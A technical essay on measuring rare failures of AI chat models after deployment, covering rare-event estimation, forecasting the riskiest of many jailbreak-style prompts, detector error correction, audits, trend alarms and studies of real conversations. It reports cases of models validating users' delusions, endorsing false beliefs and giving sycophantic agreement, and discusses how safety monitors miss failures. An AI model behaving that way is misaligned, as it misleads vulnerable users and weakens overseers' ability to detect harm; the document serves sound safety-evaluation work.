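Wu and Hilton experimented on models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any chat assistant. They fed these models random strings of tokens and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and each of eight kinds of input, they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed the methods they were testing to use only about 65,000.

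Wu and Hilton tried importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token likely, and extrapolation from the model's internal activity, which doesn't require finding such an input. Importance sampling did better, but they remain interested in extrapolation because a search can fail. For example, they imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse. No search would find an input that gives a chosen code, but the codes behave like random numbers, so it is easy to calculate how often that code should appear.

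Multilevel splitting had already worked for image-recognition systems, where a program can change an image slightly and measure the effect. Text is harder because there is nothing halfway between two words. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoided this problem by applying splitting to the model's internal activity, which consists of continuous numbers. They used the same small models and test as Wu and Hilton.

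Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton's main extrapolation method never did this, but it tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer to the true values on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The best method therefore depends on how bad underestimates are compared with overestimates. Suppose one estimator is always off by a factor of four, too high half the time and too low the other half. Another is always five times too high. If overestimates and underestimates are equally bad, the first estimator is better. But Wu and Hilton scored estimates with a formula that penalizes underestimates more. If *s* is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is *s* − ln *s* − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one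 ten times too high. By this measure, the second estimator is better, with an average penalty of 0.81 compared with 1.12 for the first.

Parulekar and Liu found the same reversal in their data. When they penalized both kinds of error about equally, splitting did better than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly as well on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model would probably prefer the cautious method, while one choosing which of a thousand possible failures to investigate first might prefer the more accurate one.

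Wu and Hilton's formula would give an estimate of zero an infinite penalty. They avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates to fit the known answers, which a developer facing a new failure would not have. Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule instead gives a zero a large but finite penalty. This makes the comparison fairer, although the reference values for the rarest tokens are imprecise, because 4.3 billion inputs produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

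These are still experiments on toy models with random input. Parulekar and Liu also point out that their sampler may find patterns of internal activity that no actual text would cause. They describe the estimates as a diagnostic, not as proof that a model is safe.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Importance sampling can estimate the risk of a prompt the tester already has. But after release, users will send millions of untested prompts, and because rewording a prompt can greatly change its risk, a few may be far more dangerous than any in the test. Jones and colleagues tried to predict how risky the worst of these prompts would be.

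They first measure the per-query risk *p* of each prompt in a test set, then convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. Higher risks have higher scores. A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 100 has a score of −1.53, and one in two has a score of 0.37.

The next step uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods and storms. In many kinds of data, the highest values become rarer in a regular way. If the scores follow the most common pattern, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they find the score that only 1 in *n* prompts should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

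Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in a million, and the worst has a risk of 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the forecasts in the last two rows.

| Share of prompts with at least this risk | Score | Per-query risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 460 |
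| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |

The score goes up by the same amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. A line through the ordinary logarithms of the risks would instead have multiplied the risk by 100 at every step, reaching 100% at 100,000 prompts and an impossible 10,000% at the next step. The double logarithm prevents this because every score corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1.

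Running each of these 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have produced no failures. The forecast is possible only because the per-query risks distinguish prompts that came close to causing a failure from those that did not.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the risks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of those models before safety training. Then they used small samples of the requests to forecast the worst risks in much larger samples.

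Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst risk in 86% of cases. Across all the tests of worst-query risk, some of which started from only 100 requests, the figure was 72%. The average error across these tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

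The researchers compared their forecasts with those of a simpler method, the log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from it. The baseline underestimated the worst risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Typical prompts seem to be a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. The straight line errs on the side of caution, which is usually better for safety decisions, but a developer relying on it would still be too optimistic about a third of the time.

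They also forecast the chance that at least one reply in a whole deployment would be harmful, which can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. Forecasts made from 1,000 requests were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

In most of these experiments, the researchers saved money by calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could do without sampling any replies. A reply that gave the same information in a different order would not have counted, even if a judge would have called it harmful. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checking each reply for a telltale word. The highest risks still followed roughly straight lines for many of the substances. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst request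 would succeed more than half the time.

All of these Claude models date from 2024, so the accuracy figures may not apply to current ones. Angell and colleagues ran a newer test of a related forecast. They pooled their 7,725 reworded requests, estimated the risk of each, and used a random 30% to predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but almost every request in the larger group had other rewordings of the same question in the smaller one, so the "unseen" prompts were not very new. The researchers also used the observed risks directly instead of fitting a line. That method cannot predict a risk higher than the highest in the sample, so it does not test the extrapolation on which Jones and colleagues' forecasts depend.

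The two methods could work well together. Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence because sampling enough replies took too much compute. They suggested that importance sampling could reduce the compute needed, and Angell and colleagues have since shown that it can. A developer could use importance sampling to measure the risk of a thousand realistic prompts, then fit the line to the ten worst.

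### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | What can make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | The model's weights (its internal numbers), to make an altered copy; the probability of each reply under both models; a reliable judge | The copy rarely produces some of the original's failures |
| Multilevel splitting | The ability to pause replies and continue them; a score for progress towards the failure; a reliable judge | The failure comes without warning, or the score ignores some routes to it |
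| Tail forecasting | Accurate per-query risks for at least a few hundred prompts; prompts like those in use | Users change what they ask, or the line bends beyond the test data |

Developers can use importance sampling on their own models because they have the weights, but outside testers can usually use it only on models that are free to download. Splitting requires less access, since Liu and colleagues' method can group replies by a harm score alone, without looking inside the model. It was less accurate that way, with the error rising from 26% to 61% for the request about illegal goods.

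Forecasting requires test prompts that resemble real ones, and a developer can take these from past traffic, as it does when it replays real conversations with an unreleased model. Past traffic won't help against attackers who change their prompts once they see what the model refuses. Jones and colleagues also never forecast more than about a thousandfold beyond their test set, but in the running example, going from 1,000 test conversations to a single day's traffic would mean extrapolating ten thousandfold from a line fitted to ten points.

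All of these methods rely on a judge or some other rule to recognise failures, and importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. In the first worked example, the altered copy gave a harmless reply 80% of the time, and the original did so almost every time. A harmless reply would therefore have a weight of about 1.25, so if the judge mistook one in 1,000 replies for a harmful one, the estimate would rise by 0.00125, more than twelve times the true risk. A tester should read any flagged reply with a large weight before trusting the result, which takes little time because there are normally only a few.

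None of these experiments estimated the risk of a long conversation. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend importance sampling to long conversations by using a simulated user. The same simulated user talks to both models, so its messages do not affect the weights, but the weights of all the model's replies multiply together. The problem of a few enormous weights would therefore get worse with every turn, and the estimate would apply only to people who behave like the simulated user.

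## Turning flagged conversations into rates and trends

Once a model is in use, its developer can look for actual failures instead of forecasting them. A detector can search every conversation, but the number it flags may be a poor estimate of the number of failures.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the developer in the running example has a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Of the day's 10 million conversations, 500 contain the failure, and the detector flags 450 of those. It also flags 1% of the other 9,999,500, or about 100,000. Precision is therefore about 0.45%, and a reviewer who picked flagged conversations at random would read more than 220 for every real failure.

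A flag raises the probability of a failure about ninetyfold, from 0.005% to 0.45%. Almost all flags are still false because harmless conversations outnumber failures by 20,000 to one. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 0.50%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 4.3%.

*Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) compares OpenAI's monitoring to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI accepts some false positives to get useful recall. It also warns that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can significantly change its reported figures.

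### Adding a second stage

A developer can send the flagged conversations to a slower, stricter judge. The table shows two possible results, both with a judge that recognises 90% of the real failures it receives.

| Flagged by | Real failures | Harmless conversations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 450 | 99,995 | 0.45% | 90% |
| Both stages, if the judge keeps 1% of false alarms | 405 | 1,000 | 29% | 81% |
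| Both stages, if the judge keeps 10% of false alarms | 405 | 10,000 | 3.9% | 81% |

Precision improves greatly, but recall falls to 81% (90% of 90%). The last row may be more realistic than the one above it, because any harmless conversation that reaches the judge has already been wrongly flagged by one detector. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations will probably flag a higher share of these, such as novelists asking about poisons.

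Because a first-stage flag only triggers a closer look, the developer can set a low threshold for flagging. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic describes a first stage that uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a low-compute probe with two thresholds. The probe classifies cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model classifies those in between.

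This works only if the first stage ranks conversations well. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested a low-compute filter in front of a model that detects pop-ups covering web pages. The filter scored nearly every page close to 0.5, so halving the detector's work meant missing about a third of the real pop-ups.

### Correcting the flag rate

If the developer knows the detector's error rates, it can estimate prevalence without checking any flags. Let θ be the prevalence, *r* the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *F* the share of all conversations that the detector flags. Real failures contribute *r*θ to the flag rate, and harmless conversations contribute *f*(1 − θ):

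*F* = *r*θ + *f*(1 − θ) = *f* + (*r* − *f*)θ

Solving for θ gives

θ = (*F* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, the flag rate is 1.00445%, so the estimate is 0.00445% divided by 0.89, or 0.005%. This matches the true rate of 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose the detector's true false-positive rate is 1.01%, but the developer still believes it is 1%. The flag rate rises to 1.01445%, and the estimated prevalence more than triples, to about 1 in 6,200. If the true false-positive rate is 0.99%, the estimate is negative. The formula subtracts the false-positive rate from the flag rate, and the two are almost equal, so a tiny error in either can be larger than the difference between them.

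Avoiding such errors takes an enormous number of labels. To measure a 1% false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, people would have to confirm that about 990,000 conversations are harmless. To reduce the standard error of the estimated prevalence to a fifth of the true value, they would need about 125 million harmless conversations. They could get the same precision without the detector by reading 500,000 random conversations, which would contain about 25 failures.

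The correction works much better when the thing measured is common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges that mark answers right or wrong. The paper estimates the judge's error rates from answers that people have also marked, and its confidence intervals allow for the uncertainty in those estimates. In one example, about 200 human labels give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. That could be precise enough for a benchmark of ability, but 10 percentage points is 2,000 times the prevalence in the running example.

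With too few labels, the correction can produce impossible results, such as negative rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples for estimating one error rate on a set of films, and three of its four corrected figures were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. This makes the estimates too high on average, because it raises some that are too low without lowering any that are too high.

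Comparisons between models can also go wrong when a tester measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another's, a problem Fiedler (2026) studied in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Any mismatch between the judge's error rates on the two models is divided by *r* − *f*, so a weak judge magnifies it. On a set of biology questions, *r* − *f* for one judge was 0.38 with one model's answers and only 0.09 with the other's. Reusing the error rates there could make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A developer that replaces its model but keeps the old error rates could similarly report an improvement that never happened.

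*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles these problems. For more than a year, Pinterest has used a language model as a judge to estimate each day what share of views go to images and other posts that break its rules. If 0.1% of views break a rule and the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of that figure. In the running example, false positives make up more than 99% of the flag rate, so the developer would badly need the correction but would have little reason to trust the result.

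### Auditing by score

A more reliable approach is stratified auditing, in which people read a sample of conversations drawn far more heavily from the groups where failures are likely. Suppose reviewers in the running example read every conversation that both stages flagged (taking the better of the two second-stage results), 5,000 that only the first stage flagged, and 5,000 that neither flagged.

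| Group | Conversations | Real failures | Read | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both stages | 1,405 | 405 | 1,405 | 405 | 405 |
| Flagged by the first stage only | 99,040 | 45 | 5,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 9,899,555 | 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate for each group is the number of failures found divided by the fraction of conversations read. In the middle row, reviewers read about 1 in 20 conversations, so two failures become an estimated 40. The group estimates add up to 445, fairly close to the true 500, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the detector's false-positive rate. A random sample of the same size, 11,405 conversations, would have had a 57% chance of containing no failures.

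Pinterest uses a form of importance sampling instead of fixed groups. Each post's chance of selection depends on its views and a risk score. For the same labelling cost, the sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one chosen by views alone. The risk score does not have to be accurate. When Dobi and colleagues made it much worse in a simulation, the estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, though the confidence intervals grew 63% wider.

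Sampling that follows the score too closely makes the estimates less precise. With the most aggressive setting in the simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with a moderate setting because a few very large weights dominated the estimates, as in the earlier example with the story.

Dividing the traffic into groups and favouring high scores when sampling within each group can give some protection against a poor score. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested this on six datasets. On a handwritten-digit dataset where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, the method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about one-ninth that of random sampling. On another digit dataset, favouring high scores without grouping worked better.

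### The failures that nothing flagged

The audit's weak point is the bottom row. Reviewers read 5,000 unflagged conversations and found no failures, but by the rule of three, the full set of unflagged conversations could still contain up to about 5,900. The first stage's recall could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to nearly 100%.

Recall is the hardest of these quantities to measure because it depends on failures the detector missed, which are scattered among millions of harmless conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 198,000 unflagged conversations to expect to find one missed failure. If they read only 5,000 and happened to find one, it would count as 1,980 failures, and the estimated total would rise from 445 to about 2,400.

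A judge can also seem accurate while missing every failure. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example of 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that passes all five and wrongly flags five safe ones agrees with doctors on 90% of the notes, but its recall is zero. The paper also cites a real test of a system that advises on children's health. The judges in that test agreed with doctors on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that doctors rated unsafe.

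Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases, because reviewers would otherwise not see the failures that the judge misses. They would also hide the judge's verdict from the reviewers, since it could sway them. In a study of breast X-rays that they cite, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

Other ways to estimate recall take less work but have weaknesses. A developer can write conversations that contain the failure and see how many the detector flags, but real failures may be harder to detect. The developer can also use failures found by other means, such as user reports. If users report 20 real failures and the detector flagged 18 of those conversations, its recall on them is 90%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 99%. However, users only report failures they notice. A user who believes that his neighbours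 are spying on him, for example, is unlikely to complain that the assistant agreed. Obvious failures are probably also easier for the detector to catch, so user reports may overstate its recall on failures in general.

Uncertain recall is less of a problem for estimating trends than for estimating totals. A developer can measure a trend without knowing recall, as long as recall stays the same. For example, if a monitoring system always catches 81% of failures, a 30% rise in confirmed failures means a 30% rise in all failures.

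### Telling a rise from chance

Suppose reviewers confirm an average of four cases a day in which the assistant recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. If the cases occur independently and at a constant rate, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* cases is *e*^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!, and the standard deviation is √λ. With an average of four, the standard deviation is two, and about 5% of days will have eight or more cases. An alarm set at eight would therefore go off about every three weeks even if the underlying rate had not changed.

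The average has to be adjusted for traffic, since twice as many conversations should produce twice as many cases. Real failures also tend to cluster, for instance when a popular video leads thousands of people to ask the same question. Counts then vary more than the Poisson formula predicts, so false alarms become more common.

A rise from four cases a day to six is hard to see on any single day, but the extra cases accumulate in a running total. CUSUM, the running total that SafeDream used for the turns of one conversation, can also track daily counts. The version in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) subtracts both the normal average and an allowance, which keeps small random excesses from accumulating. A common allowance is half the rise that the developer wants to detect, or one case a day here. The developer subtracts five from each day's count, adds the result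 to the total, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. In this series, the true average rises on day 6, and the alarm sounds when the total reaches eight.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| CUSUM total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The alarm sounds on day 10, although no single day was very unusual. With these settings, a false alarm happens about once every 170 days, and the alarm takes about eight days on average to detect a rise to six cases a day. An alarm based on single days would need a threshold of ten or eleven cases for a similar false-alarm rate, and would take 12 to 23 days to detect the same rise.

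Raising the CUSUM threshold reduces false alarms but slows detection. *KAISEN* (2026) used CUSUM to monitor a medical model for a growing performance gap between two groups of patients. At a middle setting, it detected 40 of 48 simulated changes, after an average of about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. No setting detected all 48 changes.

Applying CUSUM to a classifier's raw scores instead of confirmed failures makes a rare failure much harder to detect. In a simulation in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the smallest change CUSUM could reliably detect in raw scores affected 4% of inputs. The failure in the running example affects 0.005% of conversations, so the developer should chart confirmed failures. The paper also does not establish how CUSUM behaves when harmless traffic changes. CUSUM raised constant false alarms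 in one run, but its false-alarm rate barely changed in another run of nominally the same experiment.

Even a genuine rise in the count may not be caused by a change in the model. Dobi and colleagues found that daily changes in many of Pinterest's figures came more from labelling mistakes and changes in what people posted than from sampling error. When a figure jumps, Pinterest runs the judge again on the same posts and has experts check those that influenced the result most. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest regularly running the judge on a fixed set of cases that people have already labelled, because a change in its verdicts on those cases would show that the judge has changed.

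### Watching many categories at once

A developer will usually want to track many kinds of failure, perhaps in several languages. If it keeps 100 independent charts like the one above, one of them will give a false alarm about every two days.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of charts. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% in a weekly test of 100 categories, each category is allowed a 0.05% chance. For the CUSUM charts, the threshold rises from 8 to about 19. False alarms across all the charts then return to about one every six or seven months, but each chart takes about 19 days instead of eight to detect a rise from four cases a day to six.

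If investigating an alarm takes little work, the developer may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the average share of alarms that are false. For each category, the developer calculates a p-value, the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed if nothing has changed. It then sorts the 100 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, and so on. It finds the last p-value below its limit and investigates that category and all those before it. If the categories are independent, at most 10% of the alarms will be false on average.

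These corrections work only if the developer counts every comparison it makes. If someone looks through 100 charts, notices a bump in the one for Portuguese conversations about medicines, and tests only that chart, they have still made 100 comparisons.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A chart can track only the kinds of failure that someone has already named. To estimate how many failures are of unknown kinds, the developer can sort the confirmed failures by kind and count the kinds that appear only once. If 200 confirmed failures include 14 such kinds, the next confirmed failure has about a 7% chance (14/200) of being a new kind.

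This is because any of the 200 failures could have been the last to arrive. The last failure would have been of a new kind if no other failure was of the same kind, which is true of 14 of the 200. *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that the statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, who developed it while working on the German Enigma code.

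The Good–Turing estimate is slightly too high on average. If one kind of failure makes up a share *p* of all failures, its expected contribution to the estimate from *n* failures is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). The chance that the next failure is the first of that kind to be seen is *p*(1 − *p*)^*n*, which is slightly smaller.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using the estimate to decide when software is ready for release. They call it an upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect, but it is an upper bound only on average. When they simulated 25 encounters with 20 equally common defects, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the simulations. The general guarantee quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) is also loose. At 95% confidence,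 it places the estimate within 36 percentage points of the truth for 200 failures and within 3.6 points for 20,000. These margins cover the worst case, so the actual error will often be smaller.

How the developer sorts the failures matters at least as much. Almost all of the 200 failures will be unique if reviewers treat every differently worded poison recipe as a new kind, but hardly any will be if they group all dangerous advice together. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that counting paraphrases separately raises the estimate. The developer should therefore settle the sorting rules before counting.

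The 200 failures also have to be a fair sample of those that users encounter. A list with one entry per problem would make every failure look unique, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out. Failures that the detector cannot recognise never enter the sample, so the 7% applies only to new kinds of failure that the same detector and reviewers would catch.

### The comparison with drug safety

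Drug regulators have for decades collected reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale, because a trial of a few thousand patients is too small to reveal a reaction that affects one person in 50,000. The World Health Organization's database combines reports from 150 countries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar system for AI, with reports from both developers and users.

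Analysts search drug reports for reactions that are unusually common among reports about one drug. If fainting appears in 4% of reports about a new drug and 1% of reports about all others, the new drug deserves attention. But the regulator does not know how many people took the drug without any problem, so this comparison cannot give the rate of fainting among people who took it. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* adds that many reactions go unreported, others are reported several times, and news coverage or lawsuits can prompt a wave of reports.

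Finding possible signals is also far easier than confirming them. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, followed up 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs. They found no study that confirmed any of them, and one study that found no link. Some of the suspicions may be correct, but an analyst can quickly compare hundreds of drugs and reactions, and some will look alarming by chance. An AI developer with a hundred charts and nobody to investigate the alarms would end up with a similar list of unconfirmed suspicions.

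Some medical systems have the denominator needed to calculate a rate. The US Vaccine Safety Datalink uses health records, so it can compare reactions with the number of people vaccinated, and it repeats its tests every week. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the Datalink's methods in which an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, the opposite of what earlier studies had suggested. The recorded rate of seizures had been rising, probably because data collection had improved. A developer that introduces a better detector in the same week as a new model could similarly mistake improved detection for a higher failure rate.

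AI developers have some advantages over drug regulators. They know how many conversations took place, and they often have a full record of what the model wrote. A drug report may leave out the dose or the patient's other medicines. But a transcript usually ends before any harm to the user's health occurs, while doctors can sometimes follow such harm in their patients for years.

The comparison with drugs is weakest when reports span a long period. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that a drug has a stable chemical composition, while AI systems change and depend heavily on how people use them. Ten years of reports about a drug can all concern the same substance, but an AI developer may replace its model after a few months, and the old model's failure rate is then only a rough guide to the new one's.

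## What studies of real conversations have found

Reviewers have to read flagged conversations to audit them, which raises privacy concerns because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. There are also too many conversations for staff to read more than a tiny fraction. Developers therefore have language models do most of the reading and give researchers only summaries and totals.

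### How software summarises private conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this purpose, since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user wants done. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters. Another model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and short description for it. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy that staff can browse. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

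Clio protects privacy at four points. The first model has instructions to leave identifying details out of its answers, and the second has similar instructions for its descriptions. Software discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes clusters that still contain private information. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final clusters.

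They also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, and it put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But a topic is much easier to recognise than a model's bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions.

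Clusters are a poor way to count harms, according to the same guidance. If a researcher asks Claude what it did wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault every time. It also tends to exaggerate, and may describe simple agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends counting with fixed categories and using clusters only to see what each category contains.

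Clusters can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, Clio showed that many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed the accounts. Clio also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

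### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used this approach on about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgements with Claude's, or hand personal decisions over to Claude. They rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected would be mild, supporting a questionable belief would be moderate, and confirming a delusion or supplying made-up information would be severe.

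A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of the original sample, or about 1,140 conversations. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds was less common, but occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. The 100 million is an assumption, not a count of Claude's traffic. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary considerably between companies, because models behave differently and attract different users.

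Some of the severe cases closely resemble the earlier example of the lonely user who thinks his neighbours are spying on him. In one cluster of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", typically over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. Across the moderate and severe cases, Claude more often endorsed what users already believed than invented something false. Most of these conversations got worse as they went on, which fits the experiments with simulated users.

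The rate varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. A developer whose test conversations were mostly about programming would therefore see very little of this problem.

### How far to trust the 0.076%

To check Claude's ratings, a person rated 50 conversations on the three kinds of disempowerment and four related conditions, such as the user's vulnerability. Claude's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level of it 96% of the time.

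Rating errors of just one severity level can greatly distort a count of severe cases. The study's clusters cover about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion, with roughly five rated moderate for every one rated severe. If Claude had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, more than half of the cases rated severe would be moderate. Fifty conversations are too few to show whether this happened, and the study's confidence intervals account for chance in the sampling but not for mistakes in the ratings.

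The screening step causes an error in the other direction. In a test on 5,000 conversations that users had rated, it discarded about 12% of those that the full classifier would have labeled moderate or severe. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.076%, and a developer would need many more human labels to correct for detector error. Sharma and colleagues say that their method does not give high-precision estimates. The result is good evidence that such conversations happen regularly, but the figure of 76,000 a day is only a rough estimate.

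### Potential harm and actual harm

A conversation with severe potential might do no damage. The user may ignore Claude's agreement or talk to a sensible friend the next day. Sharma and colleagues therefore also searched the moderate and severe cases for signs that something had actually happened. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. In another 0.018%, users had typically sent a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it. (The two groups may overlap.)

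The researchers think these figures are probably minimums, because people who come to regret something seldom return to the chatbot to say so. That is plausible if the labels are right, but the researchers checked them against only a handful of examples. A transcript also can't show what the user would have believed without Claude. Someone who arrived convinced of a conspiracy might have stayed just as convinced after talking to a better model, or without talking to anyone.

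Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, although users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it were much less pleased. User approval also made the A/B test of GPT-4o's sycophantic update misleading.

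In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, but the rise continued over several months, and a different mix of users may have given feedback. People may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Researchers cannot separate these explanations using the old conversations alone, because those don't show what another model would have written. Replaying the conversations with a different model is one way to find out.

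### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The last column below shows OpenAI's percentages multiplied by 800 million weekly users, a figure Sharma and colleagues cite for that period.

| Sign of trouble | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
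| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories also overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people more than once.

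These numbers describe users, not failures by ChatGPT. To know how common failures are, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to such messages. If it responded badly to 1% of the messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, there would be one such failure in every 200,000 messages overall, and at 20% there would be one in every 10,000.

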